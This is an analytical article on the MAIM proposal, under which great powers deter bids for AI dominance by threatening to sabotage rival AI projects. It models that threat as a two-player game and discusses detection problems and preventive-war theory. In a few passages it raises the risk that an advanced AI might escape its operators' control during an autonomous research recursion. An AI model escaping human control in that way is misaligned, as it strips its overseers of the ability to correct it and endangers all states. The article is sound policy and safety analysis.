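# Mutual assured AI malfunction: does deterrence by threatened sabotage hold up in game theory?

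## What the proposal says

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a form of deterrence in which great powers don't try to dominate artificial intelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 policy paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) asked what governments would do as one of them neared superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

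MAIM is one part of a larger strategy. The other two parts, both fairly conventional, are nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and other dangerous users) and competitiveness (above all, making more chips at home). Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, endorse both but dispute MAIM at length. Mazarr's essay for the research institute RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, treats MAIM as the part on which the rest depends.

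### The strategies it rejects

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject three other strategies before proposing deterrence. The first is a hands-off policy with no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, which they consider neither credible nor coherent for national security. The second is a voluntary moratorium, in which states stop development either immediately or once AI systems show some hazardous ability. They object that militaries want many of those same abilities and that, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The third is a national project aimed at monopoly, modeled on the Manhattan Project, in which one country reaches superintelligence first and uses its lead to stay ahead. They argue that a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and they doubt that rivals would wait for it to finish.

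The last two objections are that a moratorium would fail for lack of enforcement and that a monopoly project would fail because it would provoke other states into attacking it. MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks for the enforcement that a moratorium lacks.

### From superintelligence to sabotage

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence well ahead of everyone else endangers its rivals' survival, whether or not it keeps control of the system.
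2. Rivals can spy on large AI projects, and disrupt them, with relative ease.
3. Rivals will therefore disable any project that amounts to a bid for dominance.
4. States foresee this and do not make the bid.

The proposal starts from the premise, as summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, that a state that keeps control of its superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security, and a state that loses control could undermine everyone's. A rival therefore has reason to act even without knowing how well the other side's safety research is going. Promises of good behavior would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, remark that an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends would not reassure Russia.

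In this account, the rival fears that the other country will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that not even a nuclear-armed state could resist effectively. If both countries advanced at about the same pace, neither would have much reason to attack, however capable their systems became.

Hendrycks and Khoja base their claim that projects are vulnerable on the physical facts of AI development in 2025. Frontier systems needed hardware worth billions of dollars, in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories was lax. Hendrycks and Khoja also judged the supply chains for the best chips fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. These facts describe one stage of the technology, and a government with enough money and time could change some of them, which is why much of the later dispute concerns hiding, dispersal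 and fortification.

The claim that rivals will act is meant to apply whichever country is ahead. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time op-ed in which the paper's authors presented it to a wider public, asks American readers to imagine Beijing close to superintelligence. It suggests that Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same if the positions were reversed. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, since China can hope to compete in AI without it and Russia cannot.

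The assumption most easily taken for granted is that sabotage would lead to restraint. Delaney restates the argument with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur, and includes a separate premise that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The argument needs that premise because a state under attack might instead rebuild, strengthen its defenses or retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposals would be useful even against a state that kept racing, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions in doing so. That is a reasonable point, but it defends something weaker than deterrence, because the state would still be racing, only more slowly.

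### The escalation ladder and the red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to respond gradually, and they arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from the least open and destructive to the most. The first step is espionage, which a state uses to learn how far a rival project has come. Next is covert sabotage, which damages the work without revealing who did it. The later steps are overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes on AI facilities, and finally broader hostilities that extend beyond AI. They call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks".

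*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for a saboteur to escalate gradually. The other side gets a chance to back down at each step, and the saboteur, who cannot be sure beforehand what will work, finds out whether harsher measures are needed. Hendrycks and Khoja see another use for the early steps. Where talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, the saboteur can use a limited attack to signal that the other side has crossed a line.

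The red line is the point in a rival's AI development at which a state threatens sabotage. The proposal's main example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their own successors. Hendrycks has described it as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing the work. Research in which people use AI as an assistant, however heavily, does not count.

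Hendrycks and Khoja chose this example because a recursion would bring both of the feared outcomes closer. It is the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one, since the leader's research would speed up while everyone else's did not. It could also plausibly lead to a loss of control, because humans would supervise very little of what the systems did. They think this second risk would alarm even the allies of a country that began a recursion. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene, though critics doubt that anyone could detect its start in time.

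MIRI objects that the original paper never defines its red line precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require precision. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja do accept that a threat to sabotage anyone who reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed test) would be too vague to influence anyone's behavior.

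### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to stay stable without effort, so they propose measures to maintain it. States should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that a government that discovers a limited attack on an AI project does not mistake it for the start of a general war. They should build datacenters in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. They should also leave those datacenters unfortified, because burying them would remove other states' power to stop the project, and those states might strike before the work was finished.

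Inspections, partly by AI systems, would let governments check on each other without relying wholly on spies. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand these inspections. Governments should also suppress chip smuggling, since smuggled chips could equip a datacenter that rivals don't know to watch. The op-ed in Time compares AI chips to uranium and calls for strict records of their movements. It also calls for the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattack and its surveillance of foreign AI programs, so that it could carry out the sabotage it threatens.

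Several of these measures require a state to stay exposed on purpose. Delaney writes that a government that prefers MAIM to an open race might forgo the highest level of cybersecurity for its AI projects, so that rivals could monitor them and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and the same strategy includes nonproliferation, which depends on preventing theft. Cooperation is another difficulty. A commenter who defended the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay thought that a state could impose some of the conditions alone, for instance by threatening to attack any large underground datacenter while a rival was still building it, but that others would need both sides to agree. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise say that a minimal form of MAIM requires no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

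They intend the arrangement to be temporary. They hope it would hold off destabilizing projects, and the conflict these would bring, for some years, until states could move to a form of deterrence that they could verify better. The original paper ends with a similar prospect, in which the standoff gives way to slower development supervised by several states.

### Prediction or recommendation

The paper presents MAIM as both a forecast and a policy. It claims that states already deter one another in this way, or soon will, because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and rivals have strong reasons to attempt it. It also argues that states should preserve this deterrence and make it safer. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* reports both claims, that deterrence is a natural outcome of the AI race and that the United States and China would have to work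 to maintain it.

Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear which of the two the authors meant and accused them of obfuscating the difference. The paper's defender in the comments conceded that it "could have been clearer". The tense also varies. In the paper, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, yet the answer to one of the appended questions refers to a situation that "may soon exist" and denies advocating it. In Time, MAIM "will become the default regime". By September 2025 the term's meaning had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as unstructured preemption, with states attacking whenever they become alarmed, and reserve the name MAIM for the steadier arrangement their measures would create.

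The difference matters because each claim depends on different evidence. If MAIM were already in force, one would expect some sign of it, and MIRI asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, beyond export controls. Their absence does not show much, because covert sabotage leaves few public traces and states may not make threats until somebody nears a red line. Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest with no approaching moment of defeat. This is stronger evidence, because a state can hardly be deterred by a danger its leaders have not considered. The descriptive claim therefore seems better read as a forecast about the approach to superintelligence than as a report on the present.

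Judging the normative claim requires comparing deterrence by sabotage with other policies. Delaney notes that the result depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future that the United States shares with China. People who agree about what states will do can still disagree on all of these, so someone could expect sabotage and also think it is bad.

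### The terms of deterrence theory

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it less attractive. Schaub (2009) describes this using expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their likelihood. The party under threat compares the expected value of complying with that of defying, and the threat works if defying has the lower value.

A threat can deter an act in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, which reduces its expected benefit. Swan's example in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* is a car owner who fits a theft-prevention device to a parked car. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, as when a shop warns that it will prosecute thieves as well as take back the goods. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, because the saboteur targets only the AI project, but the top step is punishment. MIRI draws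 attention to this change because strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory.

A threat is credible if the threatener would still find it worth carrying out when the time came. A parent who threatens to cancel a prepaid family holiday over an untidy bedroom has not made a credible threat. MIRI divides credibility into capability (the technical means to act) and will (the resolve to act despite the harm to oneself).

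A threat also needs assurance, meaning the other side must believe that it will not be attacked or dominated anyway if it holds back. A tenant threatened with eviction over loud music has little reason to turn it down if he expects to be evicted either way. Mazarr proposes basing a whole policy on assurance, starting with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress, though he admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

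In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the right, for example, a driver who alone moved to the left would only cause a crash. MAIM would be an equilibrium if a state did best by holding back, given that its rival would sabotage a race, and if the rival did best by keeping to that policy. One early critique, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM does not settle into any such equilibrium and on that ground calls the concept "demonstrably false". Whether this is right depends on how much the winner of a race would gain, how often sabotage would succeed, and how much harm it would bring the saboteur.

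## The threat of sabotage as a game

These quantities, with a few others, turn the proposal into a small two-player game. The builder chooses whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The rival watches and, if it detects a race, chooses whether to sabotage the project or wait. This illustrative game combines standard models of deterrence and preventive war. It is not a published result, and its numbers are arbitrary. It shows which facts MAIM depends on and how sensitive MAIM is to each.

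### Moves and payoffs

If the builder holds back, nothing changes and both players score zero. If it races, the rival detects the race in time with probability d. If the rival misses the race or leaves it alone, the race succeeds, so the builder gains G and the rival loses L. If the rival sabotages the project, it loses K whether or not the sabotage works. Sabotage stops the project with probability s, in which case the builder loses C, which covers all its losses from a failed race, from wasted money to any harm beyond the project.

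| What happens | Builder's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Builder races, and the rival misses it or waits | G | −L |
| Builder races, and sabotage stops the project | −C | −K |
| Builder races, and sabotage fails | G | −L − K |

The game leaves out the possibility that a project fails without sabotage, that sabotage delays a project without ending it, or that a rival mistakes an innocent project for a race. It also leaves out theft. The commenter who defended the original paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested counting the theft of a model as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. If added to the game, theft would reduce G and L without imposing C.

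*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies and open research questions, holds that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility and capability for sabotage. Visibility corresponds to d and capability to s. Their product, q, is the probability that a race fails when the rival sabotages every race it detects. How large q must be for stability depends on the payoffs.

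### When the threat is credible and when it deters

Game theorists solve a game like this from the last move backward, because the builder has to work out what the rival would do before it can decide anything itself. Suppose, then, that the rival has detected a race. Waiting costs it L. Sabotage costs it K, and it still loses L with probability 1 − s. Sabotage is at least as good as waiting when K + (1 − s)L is no more than L, which simplifies to:

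**s × L ≥ K**

The threat is credible if the loss the rival can expect to prevent is at least as large as the loss it would take by acting. The builder's loss, C, does not appear in this condition, so a threat can be credible even if it hurts the threatener more than the target. A rival might well accept a loss of 30 to inflict a loss of 10 if doing so also saved it from losing 100. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on credible commitments, sets out to disprove the common assumption that a credible threat must hurt its target more.

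The builder, expecting sabotage, wins with probability 1 − q and loses C with probability q. A race is therefore worth (1 − q)G − qC on average. The builder does at least as well by holding back when this is zero or less, which means:

**q ≥ G / (G + C)**

The value of q must exceed the fraction on the right, at which the builder is indifferent between racing and holding back. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, took a similar approach to nuclear war. Each superpower in that model chooses between an all-out strike and waiting, and Ellsberg looks for the probability of an enemy strike at which the two choices are equally good.

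Let G and L both be 100, K be 30, d be 0.8 and s be 0.7. Sabotage prevents an expected loss of 70, which is more than K, so the rival's threat is credible. Once the rival detects a race, it loses 60 on average if it acts and 100 if it waits. The chance that a race fails, q, is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

Whether this deters the builder depends on C. If the builder loses only 10 from a failed race, the bar is 100/110, or 0.91. The race is then worth 38.4 on average, so the builder goes ahead even though it knows the rival will probably stop it. If it loses 100, the bar drops to 0.50, the race is worth −12 on average, and the builder holds back. With the other numbers unchanged, the builder stops racing once C exceeds about 79. Whether a real builder would lose that much depends largely on whether sabotage ends its project or only delays it.

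When C is 10, neither better spying nor better sabotage would be enough on its own to make deterrence work. If sabotage never failed, q would rise only to 0.8, and if the rival detected every race, it would rise only to 0.7. The probabilities of detection and of successful sabotage would both have to reach about 0.95. Even when C is 100, the margin is small, because a fall in d from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers q to 0.49, just below the threshold.

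The rival's condition can also fail. With K at 30 and s at 0.7, the threat is credible only if L is at least 43. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring domination, because capabilities may advance gradually, the country that is behind may steal the leader's model, and its nuclear forces may still be able to retaliate. If they are right, L could be well below 43, and the rival would let the race go on. That would make MAIM unworkable but also less necessary, since the builder would have less to win and the rival less to fear. The danger arises when the gains from winning are large and governments underestimate them.

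### When the rival is racing too

So far only the builder has been able to win. Suppose that the rival is racing as well, and that it will win with probability h if the builder holds back or if sabotage stops the builder's project. Let the rival's victory cost the builder L, the same loss that the rival would suffer in the opposite case. Holding back is then worth −hL to the builder instead of zero, and a failed race costs it C + hL. Comparing the two choices again gives the earlier condition with G + hL in place of G:

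**q ≥ (G + hL) / (G + hL + C)**

The threshold rises because winning now also prevents a defeat. With C at 100 and h at 0.2, the threshold is 0.55, and deterrence barely holds. If h is 0.3 instead, the threshold is 0.57, and deterrence fails.

The builder can reduce h by threatening sabotage of its own, but this may not be enough. If it expected the rival to race regardless, and could stop that race with the same probability of 0.56, h would be 0.44 and the bar would be 0.59. The same builder would hold back if it expected the rival to do so, but would otherwise race. Each state's restraint therefore depends partly on its confidence in the other's, and the threat of sabotage has to work in both directions.

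### Why states fight over a shift in power

Where C is 10 and only the builder is racing, the builder gains 38.4 on average, while the rival loses 68, counting the races it misses. Both would be better off if the rival paid the builder 50 to hold back. The gap of 29.6 between the rival's loss and the builder's gain is waste, made up of the rival's spending on sabotage and the builder's losses from failed projects.

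Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states end up in this position. Since war destroys things that both sides value, there should always be some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, gives the example of a strong country with an 80 percent chance of winning a war against a weaker neighbor. Both would do better if the neighbor handed over 80 percent of the expected spoils and nobody fought.

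Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might miss such a bargain. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan could hardly correct them, because revealing its plan would have made winning harder. As the essay on AI and war points out, AI projects create a similar problem, because satellites can show the size of a datacenter but not what is running inside it.

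The other reason applies even when both sides know everything. Suppose two states divide something valuable every year, and one of them is about to become much stronger. It will then demand a larger share, and the other will have to agree. The growing state could promise not to do this, but no authority can enforce the promise. The most it can offer now is its entire share for this year. If that is worth less than what the declining state would lose in later years, the declining state does better to fight now. In Fearon's account, it fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects the other side to attack.

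Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia could not convincingly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the argument a more general form. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between all there is to divide and what the two sides could secure for themselves by fighting. Let w be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the increase in the growing state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one fights when:

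**Δ(1 − w) > w**

If two states are evenly matched but one will soon be certain to win a war, Δ is 0.5. The other state will fight now if war would destroy less than a third of the prize, even if neither side is mistaken about anything. Powell argues that more information can make war more likely, as it did in 1939, when Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it.

The formula assumes that war would be just as destructive after the shift, so the stronger state would have to keep conceding something to avoid one. Under that assumption, two great powers would not fight over AI, because a nuclear war would destroy much more than a third of what they are competing over. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the need for those concessions. If the builder could later win without losses, the rival would gain nothing by waiting, and it would do better to fight now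 as long as it expected to come out of the war with anything at all. The rival might still hold back if its government thought nuclear war worse than domination, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders could take this view. Sabotage is attractive to a rival in that position because it might prevent the shift with far less destruction than a war.

The essay on AI and war estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain such an advantage. Other countries could then no longer hold it to earlier agreements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which adapts earlier games by Fearon and Powell to AI, calls this the power shift problem. A penalty that would keep a state to its word today might seem trivial to that state once it was dominant.

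In both Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, power shifts on its own, as it might through economic growth. But a state chooses whether to race for superintelligence, and a rival can try to influence that choice. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied power shifts that states cause through military investment. They found that if the investment is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If states can invest undetected, they may try to present their rivals with a finished weapon, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment.

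This result is close to the central idea of MAIM, but it supports that idea only under demanding conditions. In the sabotage game, if detection and sabotage never fail, q is 1 and the builder holds back for any C above zero. If either can fail, the size of C matters. Also, the threat in Debs and Monteiro's model is war, which would harm the builder far more than losing a project.

Fearon also notes that a growing state can sometimes avoid attack by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something similar when they gained territory and allowed their neighbors compensation. Under MAIM, the builder would give up the source of its strength in advance, so nobody would have to rely on the promises of a state that had already won.

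### How MAIM compares with nuclear deterrence

Much the same arithmetic applies to nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race to human-level AI, calculates how valuable victory must be to make a nuclear first strike worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, V the value of victory and D the damage from retaliation. Ignoring a fixed loss from acting, the strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (1 − π)D/π. This is the builder's condition with D in place of C and 1 − π in place of q.

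Under MAD, if victory is worth 100 and retaliation would inflict a loss of 10,000, about a one percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. MAIM with a C of 10 requires a 91 percent chance of stopping the project. MAIM would have to be far more reliable than MAD because it threatens a much smaller loss.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and look for each in MAIM. They consider four missing and three doubtful. The right-hand column shows where each feature would enter the sabotage game.

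| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Place in the game |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing: AI advances in small steps, with no equivalent of a missile launch | d |
| Attacks that the other side can see coming | Missing: states could hide or disperse projects, and outsiders may misjudge a system's abilities | d |
| Certainty about who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods or act without a clear operator | None directly |
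| Forces that survive a first strike | Doubtful: nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks could disable | None directly |
| Retaliation that almost always succeeds | Doubtful: a state could rebuild datacenters or move its training elsewhere | s and C |
| Weapons that stay under control | Doubtful: an advanced AI might escape its operators | G and L |
| A shared understanding of the situation | Missing: governments do not yet operate on these principles | The builder's belief about q |

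Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the standards in this list belong to a different kind of deterrence. MAD relies on retaliation, but under MAIM a state would act preemptively, disabling a project it judged an imminent threat. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because it acts before one occurs. They also argue that MAIM does not require attribution, since the risk of losing a project can discourage a state even if it would never find out who was responsible.

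Two of the seven features, attribution and a surviving second strike, are not needed, because they appear in neither condition of the game. Weak attribution may even help the rival, because a builder that cannot identify the saboteur will find it harder to retaliate, which lowers K. But Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which provides cover for sabotage. A builder that blames a failed run on bad luck loses time without learning that anyone is trying to stop it.

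Preemption has another advantage over retaliation that Hendrycks and Khoja could have pressed harder, which is that the rival in the sabotage game acts while it still has something to save. A country that has suffered a full nuclear attack has already lost most of what it was defending, and striking back will not recover it. Judged only by what the country could still save, its threat to retaliate is not credible, so nuclear powers have had to make it believable in other ways. The timing of preemption also answers part of the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff by arguing that the loser of the race could not strike back. MAIM does not depend on the loser striking back, because the rival is supposed to act before the race is over.

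The other five features still matter. A rival that acts before the finish has to estimate where the finish is, so it needs a recognizable red line and good intelligence at least as much as a nuclear power does. Unlike a missile launch, which has already happened, an imminent threat is a prediction, and a government can get it wrong. The attack also has to work. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD has survived even though reality has often strained its assumptions, but MAD had a very large C.

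In the game, the danger that an AI might escape control makes deterrence easier if the builder takes it seriously, but it also makes a failure of deterrence much worse. Suppose the builder puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. Its expected gain from an uninterrupted race falls from 100 to 60, and with C at 100 the bar drops from 0.50 to 0.38. The rival also has more reason to act, because an escaped AI would threaten it too.

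A shared understanding matters because the builder acts on its own estimate of q. If C is 100, a builder that wrongly put q at 0.3 would expect to gain 40 from a race and would start one. The rival would then carry out a threat that the builder had taken for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney worry about this kind of mistake between the United States and China.

Hendrycks and Khoja base MAIM on preemption, which also places it in the tradition of Fearon and Powell, where the threatened attack sometimes takes place. Fearon would call this attack preventive, because it responds to an expected shift in power. He keeps the word "preemptive" for cases where striking first is itself an advantage, as with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight but would also shoot the other in the back. The comparison with Iran shows that states will attack programs they fear, but if a program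 requires continuing attacks, the threat of attack did not deter it.

### Whether the game has an equilibrium

The early forum critique's claim that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium cannot be right if taken literally. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices and finite payoffs has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is for each player to choose each throw with probability one third.

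The sabotage game has an equilibrium without randomness in each of three cases. Where C is 100, the builder holds back and the rival stands ready to sabotage. Where C is 10, the builder races and the rival sabotages whatever it detects. If the rival would lose more by sabotaging than it could expect to save, the builder races and the rival waits. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for only the first outcome, so it matters which case the real world resembles.

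The critique's own argument supports the same conclusion. In its model, each state chooses between moderate development, an all-out pursuit of superintelligence and an attack on the other's project, and the state that reaches superintelligence first gets a possibly infinite payoff. The critique concludes that the all-out pursuit is always better than moderation. If so, the game does have an equilibrium, contrary to what the critique claims, but it is a bad one in which neither state shows restraint.

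Assuming an infinite payoff also decides the result in advance. As G grows, G/(G + C) approaches 1, so sabotage with even a small chance of failing could not deter a state from pursuing an infinite prize. A one percent chance of an infinite gain has the same expected value as a 99 percent chance, so better detection or sabotage could never make a difference. Governments do not reason this way about anything else. With a large but finite prize, the critique makes the more modest and plausible point that deterrence gets harder as the winner's gain increases.

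The critique also lists four ways MAIM differs from MAD: sabotage is uncertain, it threatens less than national destruction, its triggers are a matter of judgment, and the two sides' abilities are unequal. Uncertainty alone does not defeat deterrence, because a 56 percent chance of failure is enough to deter when C is 100. Unequal abilities do not defeat it either, since the basic game gives the two players entirely different roles. Vague triggers weaken deterrence by making detection less reliable. The limited harm done by sabotage is the most serious of the four differences, because it can defeat deterrence even when the rival detects most races and is willing to act.

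An equilibrium can also rest on an empty threat. If K rises to 80 and C stays at 100, the rival would lose more from sabotage than the 70 it could expect to save, so it would not act if a race began. Yet a builder that believes the threat holds back, and the rival never has to decide whether to act. This is still a Nash equilibrium, but game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every threat is credible. A standoff that met only the weaker standard could look stable for years and then fail when a builder tested the threat.

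## Can a rival see the race in time?

In the sabotage game, the rival detected 80 percent of races and never mistook an ordinary project for one. A real government would find both difficult, because it has to decide what counts as a race, look for signs of one from abroad, and interpret them before the project finishes. Missing a race may let the builder win, and a false alarm leads the government to attack a project that threatened nobody.

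### What a red line has to do

David Abecassis, who wrote the critical essay on MAIM for MIRI, gives three tests for a red line:

1. Nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing it.
2. The state making the threat can monitor it.
3. That state can communicate it clearly to the other side.

An invasion of Taiwan, which the essay uses to explain deterrence, does well on all three. China would have to launch an attack to seize the island by force, and other countries would see it. Everyone also knows which act the United States wants to deter, even though it leaves its own response ambiguous.

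An intelligence recursion is harder for a rival to spot in time, partly because of salami slicing, in which a state approaches a forbidden act in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. For example, a rival that objected when AI systems did 80 percent of AI research would have to explain why it had accepted 79 percent. AI models already speed up AI researchers' work, and MIRI expects the speedup to grow smoothly, so there may be no particular day on which assisted research becomes autonomous.

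Another difficulty is that permitted use is close to "breakout", a term from nuclear arms control for the dash from a permitted activity to a weapon. The proposal allows companies to let AI systems write commercial software on their own. The same systems could do AI research, and might soon afterward produce something like a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. MIRI objects that waiting for the recursion itself means reacting about as late as possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires that rivals be able to detect and answer a dangerous project in less time than any country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

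A state could instead draw the line at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. But AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a better programming model for its customers will probably also have a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software flaws. If they are often surprised, a foreign government that relies on intercepted messages will be surprised more often. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training run, through further training or better tools. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a large training run is relatively easy to notice, whereas a small amount of extra training on an existing model might give other countries no warning.

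### What an outsider can measure

Under the original paper's proposal, states would mainly watch computing power, chips and datacenters, along with the activities of leading scientists. In a critique for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that tracking hardware is enough. He proposes that intelligence services give equal attention to new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, and also track talent and energy. Most of these are much harder to see by satellite than a datacenter.

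His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed far less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms, so an analyst who judged DeepSeek by its chips would have underestimated it. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said that the model had surprised them.

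DeepSeek's R1 shows that counting hardware can miss progress. It is weaker evidence that a bid for dominance could go unnoticed, because R1 helped a country that was behind catch up but did not give it a decisive lead. Running thousands of AI researchers would probably also take a lot of computing power. But others learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it, which a state seeking dominance would be unlikely to do.

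Hardware can also cause false alarms. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington then attacks a project that was never a bid for dominance, and China retaliates.

Rapid AI progress makes both errors more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that would last minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could detect it, brief a government and organize sabotage before it was over. Even if the breakthrough were somewhat slower, a government with a worrying but unclear report would have to choose between waiting for a better one and attacking at once. Fear that its rival was weighing the same choice would push it toward attacking first.

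More spying could help a rival see the race in time, but it can also cause escalation. An agent who can see a laboratory's progress can often steal its discoveries, and the country being spied on cannot tell which the agent came to do. Arnold expects both sides to respond with secrecy and aggressive counterespionage, and perhaps with disinformation that understates their progress. Even though the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying, botched missions came close to causing dangerous escalations.

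The difficulty of detecting a race also differs between the two countries. Security at American laboratories has been lax, while China's government can monitor its people with few restrictions and has close ties to the country's leading firms. American analysts still learn something about Chinese work from the models that Chinese firms publish openly. Suppose that China would detect 80 percent of American races, but the United States only 60 percent of Chinese ones. If C is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, q is 0.56 for an American race and 0.42 for a Chinese one, so with a threshold of 0.50 only the United States would hold back.

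Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two scholars of arms control, assume that AI breakthroughs will be visible to other companies and governments. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they reason that private firms lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicize their achievements. They add that a visible commercial industry could also serve as cover for military work. The assumption seems sound for products a company wants to sell, but less so for research methods it uses only internally, which is where a recursion would begin.

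### Adding false alarms to the game

Adding mistaken attacks to the illustration requires f, the chance of an alarm when the builder is not racing, set at an equally arbitrary 0.1. The values of d, s and C stay at 0.8, 0.7 and 100. If the rival sabotages an innocent project, it still incurs K, and the builder loses C if the sabotage succeeds.

Without false alarms, a C of 100 was enough to make the builder hold back. With them, complete deterrence is no longer an equilibrium. If the builder were certain to hold back, every alarm would be false, and a rival that understood this would ignore them all. The builder could then race safely. Constant racing is not an equilibrium either, because the rival would act on every alarm. Racing would then be worth −12 to the builder and holding back −7, so the builder would prefer to hold back.

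The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the builder sometimes races and the rival sometimes ignores an alarm. The probabilities can also describe how unsure each side is about what the other will do, so the result can apply even if governments don't choose at random.

The builder's chance of racing has to leave the rival indifferent between acting on an alarm and ignoring it. Sabotage costs the rival 30 and saves it 70 on average if the alarm is real, so the rival is indifferent when 30/70, or 43 percent, of alarms are real. If the builder races with probability p, real alarms occur with probability 0.8p and false ones with probability 0.1(1 − p). This gives:

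**0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 0.43, so p ≈ 0.086**

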